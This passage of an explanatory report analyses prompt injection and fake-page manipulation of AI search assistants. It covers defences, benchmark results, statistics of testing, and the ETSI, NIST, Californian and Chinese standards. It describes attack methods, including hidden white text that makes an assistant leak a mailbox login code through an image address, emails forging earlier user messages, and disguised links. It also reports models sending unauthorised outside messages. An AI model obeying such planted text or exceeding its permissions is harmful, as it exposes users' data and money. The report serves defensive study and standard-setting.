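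These checks can also come too late, as the safeguard did in the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. A provider that displays an answer word by word therefore has to check links and images before the browser can load them, even if this delays the answer.

### Whether detection can ever be enough

All of these defences except blocking whole categories of source require the model or a filter to recognise that something is wrong. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can do this in every case without also blocking legitimate requests. In their example, the sender of an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act if the approval is real and refuse if an attacker invented it, but the email is the same in both cases.

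If the assistant has no way to check the approval, it must act with the same probability *p* whether the approval is real or false. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1:

$$p+(1-p)=1$$

Making the assistant more suspicious reduces the first error and increases the second by the same amount.

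The proof is sound, but it applies only when the assistant cannot distinguish the two cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved that such cases will always exist, since this depends on what the assistant can verify, for example by asking the user, consulting a company record or checking a digital signature. They argue that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. That makes further failures likely, but it does not prove the "always" in their title.

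The main experiment shows how badly a model can judge such claims. A user asked an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a summary. A second model wrote emails to the assistant to make it send an email, and revised them after each failure. These attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails without this revision. The best emails also worked on other models, in 63.3% of attempts on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

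The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and include it in the email. Ordinary software could compare the forgery with the provider's record of what the user really wrote, so this trick does not show that the problem is unsolvable. The assistant also had permission to send email when the user had asked only for a summary, which did not require it. If software had removed that permission for summaries, all of these attacks would have failed, however convincing the email was.

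### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

A provider can apply the same approach to search by ensuring that, while the model reads untrusted pages, it has no access to private data, cannot send information out and cannot take actions. This defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

Suppose a user wants insurance for a skiing trip whose dates are in an email. One process, with no access to the web, could read the mail and pass on only the two dates. Software would check that they are dates. A separate process, with no access to the mail, would then search for insurance. A hostile page could influence the recommendation, but it could not obtain the contents of the mailbox. If the product could also buy the policy, ordinary software could display the seller and price for approval, so the user would not have to rely on the model's description.

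Such limits make some tasks harder. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes processing untrusted material separately as effective, but says this adds complexity and makes it harder to combine information from several sources. For example, an assistant must process an insurer's emailed offer and web reviews together to compare them. Keeping email separate from web pages also does not make the email safe, because it contains text from strangers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that strict isolation would make an assistant ignore a genuine approval in an email. These drawbacks matter less for ordinary web searches, which usually require neither private data nor an action.

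Telling the model about a limit is weaker than enforcing it in software. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 100 scenarios, none involving an attacker, in which a colleague's email combined a permitted request with one that required sending an unauthorised message outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never sent the message, but GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12% of scenarios. Software that blocked outside messages until the user approved them would have stopped those messages too.

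Software limits can also have holes, such as the one that let SearchLeak send data out through Bing. But a provider can close such a hole, and the fix works however the attacker words the instructions. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested worked by restricting what the model could do, so their results don't show whether any particular design of this kind would survive the same effort.

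Restricting a chatbot's access does little to make its answers accurate. A chatbot with no private data and no power to act can still give an injured skier a scammer's phone number. To prevent that, the provider has to judge the sources. In a data void, a genuine directory entry and a false one may look identical, so the provider must confirm the number with the insurer or decline to give one.

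## How can a search product be tested for security?

Tests of a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, have found success rates for prompt injection ranging from 0.5% to 63%. The lowest rate comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which counts every attempt, including weak ones, by 464 participants in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's own browser test used an automated attacker, which succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with extra safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

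These figures can all be right, because the tests differed in the attacker's skills, the number of tries allowed and the target, which was never a search engine.

### What a test has to specify

A test should score attacks with different goals separately. In the SearchGEO experiments by Chen and colleagues, planted commands almost never worked, while false pages that supported each other often did, so a combined average would misstate the success rate of each.

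Testers also have to define a successful attack in advance. Some count only a clear recommendation of the attacker's product, while others include a remark that it is "worth considering". A product should also not grade its own answers. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers after successful attacks on questions about consumer technology. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings averaged 0.31 higher than those of a separate model that was not told about the attack.

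A test also needs to specify what the attacker knows and how many attempts, pages and websites they can use. An attacker who knows which model and filter the product uses, and can practise on a private account, is far more dangerous than one who publishes a single page without knowing whether it will work.

The tester must then decide whether to put the bad page directly into the results or leave the search engine to find it. Direct placement allows exact repetition, but it assumes that the attacker can already get the page into the results. That assumption is more reasonable for some pages, such as user posts. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) points out that search engines retrieve these posts based on the site that hosts them, although anyone can write the text.

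A test result applies to one version of the product on one date, because the provider may change the model, the index or the standing instructions at any time. Testing the model alone is not enough, because the software that runs it can also affect the result. Chen and colleagues ran three models in the open-source agent OpenClaw with its default settings. Pages posing as an institution then succeeded 31.8 percentage points more often on Gemini 3 Flash, but 11.4 points less often on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers also warn that cheaper subscription tiers may have weaker protection without users knowing, so a test of the paid version may not apply to the free one.

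### Planting a page among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the SafeSearch tests, which place one unreliable page among genuine search results. The researchers used a language model to generate 300 harmless questions, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and prompt injection. For each question, they fetched five real Google results and added an invented page at the end of the list. They tested 17 models, none newer than 2025, in up to three set-ups and ran each case three times. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers in more than 95% of the cases the reviewers checked.

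GPT-4.1-mini did worst, failing in 90.5% of attempts when software searched once and gave it the results, 77.8% when it could run its own searches, and 57.4% when it was part of a deep research agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, failing in 4.6% of attempts when it ran its own searches. Of the risks tested, misinformation succeeded most often overall.

GPT-4.1-mini failed partly because it stopped searching too soon. With a limit of nine searches, it failed 74.3% of the time when it could stop early and 36.7% when the software made it use all nine. A test with a single search would not have revealed this.

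SafeSearch can't be used to estimate how often people receive bad answers. The researchers kept only cases where the planted page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the genuine results did not. This removed attacks that could never work, but it also removed most of the draft cases, leaving only 6.8% of those for prompt injection. The test was lenient in another respect, because every model received the same page, which was not adapted to any of them. The researchers also left out commercial search products because the method requires access to the search tool.

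*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models. The researchers gave ten models 120 shopping questions and an offline collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which they added 770 pages promoting invented brands. They presented the same false claims in three ways: as bare assertions, inside a guide or review, and with apparent evidence such as certificates and user ratings. The table shows how often some of the models endorsed an invented brand after seeing a planted page.

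| Model | Bare assertion | Inside a guide or review | With apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

These rates are much higher than the 0.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had in SearchGEO. Bi and colleagues used different models and pages, and they also counted "worth considering" as an endorsement, which probably explains some of the gap.

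The table also leaves out every run in which the agent never saw a planted page. The published percentages are consistent with about 60 to 64 exposed runs per cell, or roughly half of the 120 questions. With so few runs, Claude Opus 4.8's 29.7% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 42%, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on bare assertions could be due to chance.

### Questions that lead to harmful pages

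In CREST-Search, the tester changes only the query, without planting anything, to find questions that make a live search model cite harmful pages already on the web. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, trained a model to write such queries by inserting keywords common on harmful sites, exaggerating a claim, or asking the search model to play a role. They tested two search versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2, using 1,500 queries per run that covered harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

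The queries exposed harmful content 80.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the best of four older methods. In 74.7% of the successful cases, the cited page was harmful but the answer was not, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed the harm.

The method is also cheap, at about $1.50 per 100 queries, so a provider could repeat it after each update. However, the result depends on how many rounds of rewriting the test allows. For harassment, the detection rate rose from 34.6% with one round to 73.8% with ten.

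The 80.5% figure comes from queries that software had optimised to produce harmful results, and ordinary users do not search like that. The fraudsters in this report also cannot choose what their victims type. A page counted as harmful if either of two automated detectors flagged it, so a news report about violence could count as a failure if one detector misclassified it. The five categories also leave out fraud, so CREST-Search has no category for a page that gives a false insurance claims number but contains no hate or violence.

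### Disguised links

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model accepts a dangerous link. It uses addresses of real malicious sites that have been disguised, for example by putting a famous domain name at the front or adding words that describe the site as a popular delivery service. It contains 61,845 disguised addresses for ten situations, such as tracking a parcel or looking for a job. The 12 models tested accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses they received. The acceptance rate was 71.5% for addresses with reassuring descriptions and 60.9% for imitations of famous sites.

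All 12 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are old by 2026 standards. If a model accepted fewer than 10% of the addresses in a given situation, the researchers used software to rewrite them and try again, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's acceptance rate for parcel tracking from 0% to 34%. The results therefore reflect how models respond to a persistent attacker more than how they respond to links people normally encounter.

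In this test, the user supplies the link, with a message that may call it the "official" page. That resembles someone pasting a suspicious link into a chatbot, but not a search engine choosing among results. The researchers scored only the model's written verdict. They confirmed that a real browser agent would open three of the sites, but did not measure what happened to users afterwards. Because the collection contains only malicious addresses, a model that rejected every link would get a perfect score. A useful test also needs harmless links to measure the false positive rate.

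### What a clean result proves

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of *p*, and a tester makes *n* independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

About 300 attempts without a success therefore support a claim that the success rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The same formula applies to false positives, so a filter that blocks none of 300 harmless test pages may still block up to 1% of harmless pages in general.

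According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a strong result, but the sample is too small to show that the problem is solved. Testers could learn more about these scenarios by repeating the attacks, but they would learn little about others.

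Attempts that share a page or a question are not independent, so a large number of attempts can contain far fewer independent observations. For example, 300 attempts might consist of ten attack texts, each tried 30 times. If each text either always works or always fails, the tester has only ten observations, and ten clean results allow a true success rate of up to 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 264 clean attempts in SearchGEO came from 44 questions. Counting each question once raises the upper bound from 1.1% to 6.6%. MalURLBench tested each model with 15,750 attempts, but it produced them by combining 15 address patterns per situation with 21 websites and repeating each combination five times.

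### What happens when the attacker tries again

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Published tests provide measured results to compare with this calculation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

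| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 47% of the time in one scenario in ten and never in the rest, the average is 4.7% per attempt, but repeated attempts will never succeed in more than 10% of the scenarios. Even so, the low rates for single attempts are misleading, because a fraudster can easily make 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times as often as Claude Opus 5.

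An adaptive attacker breaks the assumptions behind both calculations. The 3/*n* rule assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but a real attacker looks for ones the tester missed. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, even though attackers can learn from their failures. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, revising the attack after each failure raised the success rate from 0.67% to 96.7%.

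A tester has to include an adaptive attacker and report how the attacker's success rate rises with the number of attempts. The result applies only to attackers with similar skill and resources. Even if nobody breaks the product in 1,000 hours of testing, someone with a better idea might break it in a few hours.

### Laboratory tests, audits and real incidents

No single method covers both the product's behaviour and the harm to its users.

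| Evidence | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | How a model treats a bad page, under repeatable conditions | Whether the page would reach real search results |
| Live test | The deployed product, including its search step | Often, the reason for a failure |
| Outside audit | Whether a provider's claims are true | Anything the auditor has no access to |
| Bug bounty | Unexpected flaws | How often attacks succeed |
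| Incident records | Harm to real people | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws. It can uncover combinations that a standard test would not include, such as SearchLeak's use of Bing to send data out of Microsoft's Copilot. But people rarely report failed attempts, so the reports cannot be used to calculate an attack success rate. The Gray Swan competition recorded both successes and failures. Its participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%.

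Bounties also depend on what the provider accepts as a flaw. OpenAI first classed Permiso's report on ChatGPhish as not applicable. A researcher who expects the same response to a report of a manipulated recommendation may not bother to submit one.

Incident records are the only direct evidence of harm, but a drop in recorded incidents is hard to interpret. The product may have improved, attackers may have moved to another product, or victims may have stopped reporting. Providers can also turn each incident into a test case and run it against every later version.

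Tests lose value once developers have trained on them, so Gray Swan plans new competition rounds every quarter. It gives each developer the attacks on that developer's models, but has published only 95 attacks, which worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. Keeping test environments out of training is good practice, but outsiders cannot verify that the company did so.

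### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose an outside tester publishes a page containing a false claim, queries a chatbot 300 times and never sees the claim in its answers. The search step may never have retrieved the page, or the model may have received it all 300 times and rejected the claim. If the page was never retrieved, the test did not measure whether the model would reject the claim, and better search optimisation might be enough to make the attack work. To distinguish the two cases, the tester needs a record of the pages the product retrieved, including those it did not cite.

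This lack of access has already limited research. Bi and colleagues wanted to measure whether models that had accepted a false claim later corrected themselves, but they could not do so for GPT-5.6 Sol because the interface returned its searches and final answers but none of the text it wrote in between.

Auditors would also need to know which version answered each query and when the provider changed it. Otherwise, a difference between Monday's and Friday's results could come from an update, a new index or ordinary variation. Running the same query from two identical accounts at the same time would measure ordinary variation but not reveal an update. For a product that reads mail or acts for the user, auditors need test accounts filled with invented data. They also need written permission, since a provider's terms may forbid automated queries or deliberate attacks.

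The provider has good reasons not to publish all of this. Retrieval records contain users' queries, and full details of a filter would help attackers. Under a confidentiality agreement, the provider could instead give an auditor the filter details and the retrieval records for the auditor's own test queries.

### Testing on the open web without misleading people

Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. This was convincing evidence about live products because the fake pages had to compete with real ones for a place in the results. But anyone who asked those chatbots for advice could have received the same false recommendation.

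On the real web, content keeps changing and a model may remember a famous source from training. Researchers can avoid these problems by building a closed, artificial web. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) introduces miniature internets with thousands of linked articles, each labelled for accuracy and credibility. The tester knows which articles are false and can record everything the model reads, but can't use a closed web to learn how a commercial search engine would rank an attacker's page.

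Some live tests can be run without publishing a false page. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, first without web search and then with it. Search changed 46 answers, mostly towards accepting risky treatments. A tester can also publish truthful pages with distinctive wording and measure how often a product retrieves them. Multiplying that rate by the success rate of a similar false page in the laboratory estimates how often the whole attack would succeed. This assumes that the product would retrieve the false page as often as the truthful ones, but a spam filter might block it.

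If a false page has to be public, the tester can limit the danger by inventing the company as well as the claim, so that nobody has a reason to search for it. An invented company also makes the attack easier, however, because no genuine source contradicts the page. Any phone number on the page should belong to the tester and play a message that explains the experiment and asks callers for nothing. A warning on the page would protect human visitors, but the model might read it too, which would spoil the test. After deleting the page, the tester has to ask search engines to remove stored copies, because chatbots can keep returning it.

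The provider could make most of this unnecessary by adding the auditor's pages to the search results of test accounts only. The deployed product would otherwise run as usual, and the public would not see the pages. The auditor could then publish truthful pages on the open web to measure how often an outsider's page reaches the results at all, which the test accounts would not show.

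## What do existing security standards ask for?

The main security standards for AI ask for risk assessments, tests, access limits and record keeping, but they mostly leave providers to decide the minimum acceptable test result. China's national standard does set pass marks, but mainly for keeping prohibited content out of a model's answers. None of the documents in this section sets a maximum attack success rate for a search product.

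### The European standard and the UK code behind it

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers deployed AI systems, including generative AI, from design to end of life. When DSIT (2025), the UK's technology department, announced the code on 31 January 2025, it planned to submit the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard. It also promised to update the code to match that standard.

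ETSI published a first version of its AI security requirements in April 2025, with 13 principles divided into 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025). In December, a revised version became a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard, but this deadline did not apply to search providers. A European standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, and the Estonian catalogue entry for this one lists no linked directive or regulation (EVS, 2025).

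The standard assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy and maintain it. A search provider that builds its own model is both. A provider that licenses a model is a System Operator, and probably also a Developer, because it builds a search system around the model. Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data a system uses. This role suits a company database better than the open web, where an attacker may control the page.

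ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes through specially crafted inputs. This is broad enough to include both indirect prompt injection and content manipulation, but the standard mentions indirect prompt injection by name only in its introduction, which contains no requirements. Its examples of attacks to plan for are data poisoning, which it defines as corrupting training data, and two methods of extracting information about that data. None of them involves a page that the model reads while answering a query. The list is not exhaustive, so a careful provider would plan for injection anyway, but an assessor could not point to a provision that names it.

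ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They require security testing before release, but only recommend using independent testers and repeating the tests after a major update. A provider could therefore have its own staff do all the testing and decide which updates need new tests.

The standard sets no pass mark for these tests. System Operators choose their controls partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can do less. This is reasonable when the company would bear the loss itself, but in search, the loss from a stolen email or a false phone number falls mostly on the user.

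### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that many organisations adopt, but it does not regulate search providers. Its recent titles call AI systems "Super Intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards, or controls, that organisations select and adapt to their needs. It predates generative search, and in August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays to apply it to AI. The announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, tailored from a general baseline.

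NIST plans control overlays for five uses of AI, including generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and has a draft outline only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and does not write answers. Search providers still have no overlay that sets out which controls apply to a model reading web pages.

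NIST's work on the attacks themselves is further along. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies indirect prompt injection and attacks on AI agents, and pairs each type of attack with possible defences and their limits. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. These attacks include agent hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. NIST intends the classification as a common language for other standards, so a provider can use it to decide what to test but not what score to reach.

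In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits, and it excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source". As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an action caused by prompt injection therefore counts as instructed. Data theft through prompt injection could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but it would not be a control incident.

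In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. If NIST is right, passing a test before release is not enough. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May, attended by more than 400 people, found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection. An AI system may also respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

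Prompt injection is the first entry (LLM01) in the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the Top 10 as a reference. The Top 10 helps developers remember the attack, but because it is a list of risks, a product cannot pass or fail it. ETSI refers to a different OWASP publication, the AI Exchange, and states that a product can conform to its standard without it.

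### California's rule for its own agencies

A public buyer can make voluntary guidance compulsory for its own staff. The policy *Security for GenAI* (California Department of General Services, 2025) applies to all state entities. An agency must ensure that its generative AI follows SP 800-53, as a minimum baseline for meeting the state's security policies. It must also assess the risks, monitor the system in real time, report incidents and take a "zero trust" approach, which generally means checking each request for access instead of trusting everything inside the network.

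NIST describes the controls in SP 800-53 as flexible and customisable, so "minimum baseline" does not mean a fixed level of protection. Two agencies could choose different controls for the same search assistant, and they will have no official selection to copy until NIST publishes its overlay for generative AI. California's policy does not set an attack success rate either.

The policy binds the agency that uses the product, not the company that provides it. A provider that wants the state's business has a reason to supply evidence about its security, and the public may benefit if everyone gets the same product. But the provider could sell the state a restricted version and leave the public version unchanged.

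### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. A commercial catalogue entry, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists it as "recommended", so it is formally voluntary. However, it supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which gives providers a strong reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

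The table shows the main pass marks. Training data is "acceptable" if it contains no "illegal and unhealthy" information, and an answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks the standard lists.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | at least 98% acceptable |
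| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

A provider must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or unhealthy. This limit and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text, while the other marks are in an appendix of reference methods.

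To test the answers, an assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. The assessor draws 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and counts the acceptable answers. The appendix does not require anyone independent of the provider to write the questions or mark the answers.

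A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. It can also score well overall while failing completely on one risk. If only 20 of the 2,000 questions concern privacy, a model could fail all 20 and still score 99%. A model just below the pass mark could also pass by chance. If its true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, it would score 90% or more on about one random sample in six, though it would have to pass both the human and the software check.

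The two refusal tests stop a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. In this way they resemble a test that reports both the attack success rate and the false positive rate. The questions a model must answer include some about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot avoid the content rules by making its model refuse all questions on these subjects.

The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in the standard's title and throughout its text, can mean either "safety" or "security". The standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET mostly uses "safety" because the standard deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate abuse.

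Much of the standard is also about controlling content. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting separatism, as well as violence, terrorism and false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as disclosing trade secrets), harm to other people's rights (such as privacy), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services (such as medicine and finance). An accurate answer could therefore fail because it harms the national image, while a recommendation for an attacker's overpriced ski insurance policy could pass unless the assessor recognised it as false or unfair.

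The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so the 90% mark applies to the model and not to a finished search product with retrieval and filters. The test method does not involve planting a hostile page for the model to read.

### One hidden instruction under these rules

Suppose a user is signed in to a search assistant that can read their email, and asks it to summarise a web page about travel insurance. White text on the page tells the assistant to find the latest email containing a login code and put the code in the web address of an image on the attacker's server. The assistant writes a normal summary and includes the image. When the user's browser loads the image, the attacker's server logs the code. Rall and colleagues' experiment and the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot showed that each step can work.

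The provider could have removed the white text before the model read the page. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 of the ETSI standard requires checks and sanitisation of data and inputs "when designing the model". The model reads the page long after that, so a provider that had cleaned only its training data could claim to comply. Clause 5.3 of the Chinese standard is clearer because it requires continuous monitoring of the model's input to prevent injection attacks and data theft. But the assessor checks this only by reading documents that describe the monitoring system and the detection method, along with logs or records. The assessor does not have to try an attack, so a detector that misses the white text could still pass.

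ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 requires providers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks. On a strict reading, the stolen code puts the provider in breach, but probably no current assistant could meet that standard against every attacker. ETSI accepts in provision 5.1.3-4 that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls. On a looser reading, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort. Provisions 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 require security testing but don't specify which attacks to try or how many may succeed, so a provider could use a fixed collection of old attacks and never try an adaptive one.

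Provision 5.1.2-6 comes closest to preventing the theft. It requires providers to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its functions, and to assess the risks. The assistant needs the mailbox for some tasks, such as looking up the dates of a trip, but not to summarise a public page. A provider could give it mailbox access during every task and argue that the product needs this permission. If the provision applied to each task separately, the assistant could not have read the login code while summarising the page.

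If the skier were a California state employee using the assistant at work, the zero trust rule might not help either. The assistant searches the mailbox with the employee's valid permission, so a check of who is asking would find nothing wrong. The agency would also have to check what the assistant was doing at the time.

To stop the code from leaving, the provider could let the product contact only approved web addresses. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this for agents, although they wrote that advice for a different kind of incident. The approved addresses also have to be safe, since SearchLeak sent data out through Bing, which was on Microsoft's list.

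Other requirements apply after the theft. ETSI's provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions, but a log helps an investigator find the cause only if it includes the page's text and the image's address. Provision 5.2.2-4 requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, though a provider could still dismiss a valid report, as OpenAI at first did with ChatGPhish. A California agency would have to report the incident and any new attack method it identified to its oversight agencies.

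A provider could therefore still be exploited even if its model met every Chinese pass mark and it assessed the risk of injection, passed its own security tests, hired independent testers, kept logs and warned users that hidden text can mislead the assistant. ETSI's provision 5.1.3-2 requires such a warning when developers cannot resolve a threat. As long as the assistant can read mail and load images while it processes a stranger's page, an attacker who finds wording that the tests missed can steal the code.

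## What should a minimum security threshold contain?

None of the existing standards limits how often an attack on a search product may succeed. A minimum security threshold could close this gap by listing the controls a product must have, setting a measured limit on successful attacks or harm, or requiring the release decision to be based on a written argument that the product is safe enough.

### Controls, measurements and written arguments

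A list of controls works well against known design faults. SearchLeak would have failed if Microsoft's page had waited for software to check the finished answer before loading any images, and an assessor can verify a rule like that without inventing an attack. But a list does not cover weaknesses that its drafters did not foresee. A provider can also follow the wording while ignoring the purpose, for example by installing a detector that cannot find white text. The burden on a small provider depends on how much of the product it controls. A company that licenses its model and index can decide what its own website displays, but it needs the supplier's help to change how the index handles hidden text.

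A measured limit catches failures whatever their cause, including combinations of features that nobody had thought to prohibit. Providers can game it by choosing weak attacks, training the model on the test or refusing to answer difficult questions. They can also repeat the test until they pass. Suppose the rule is that no attack may succeed in 300 attempts, and the true success rate is 1%. The product then has about a 5% chance of passing once, but a provider that runs the test ten times and reports only the best result has a 40% chance:

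$$1-(1-0.99^{300})^{10}\approx 0.40$$

Every test run therefore has to count toward the result. Testing also costs about the same for a provider with a thousand users as for one with a billion, which puts small providers at a disadvantage.

In rail and nuclear engineering, the written argument is called a safety case. The provider states a claim, such as "a web page cannot obtain the user's mail", and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it. A safety case for Copilot would have included the assumption that no approved website forwards requests to other servers, and a reviewer who checked this could have found the route through Bing. Safety cases suit unusual products because the argument follows the actual design. But the provider chooses what to argue, and an internal reviewer may be under pressure to meet a launch date. A small provider with a simple product can write a short argument,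 but it may have to pay an outsider to review it.

Required controls best protect private data and accounts, because software can block an action however persuasive the attacker's text is. Answer quality depends on judgement, so it needs a measured limit. The written argument is most useful for showing how the controls and test results fit together, and for recording who decided they were good enough.

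### What CETaS proposed

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the UK's Alan Turing Institute, recommended that evaluators assess more than the model itself. Its report *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with some 50 experts to study the risks to UK national security. It adopted a framework by Laura Weidinger and colleagues with three layers: what the system can produce, how people respond to it, and which social conditions make harm more likely.

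Their worked example is election disinformation. Evaluators would compare the system's statements with a database of facts, test whether volunteers can recognise synthetic material and whether it changes their opinions, and consider wider conditions such as trust in the media and how close the vote is likely to be. The example sets no passing scores. For a false insurance claims phone number, evaluators using the same approach would measure how often the chatbot repeats the number, how many users then call it, and how many people ask the question.

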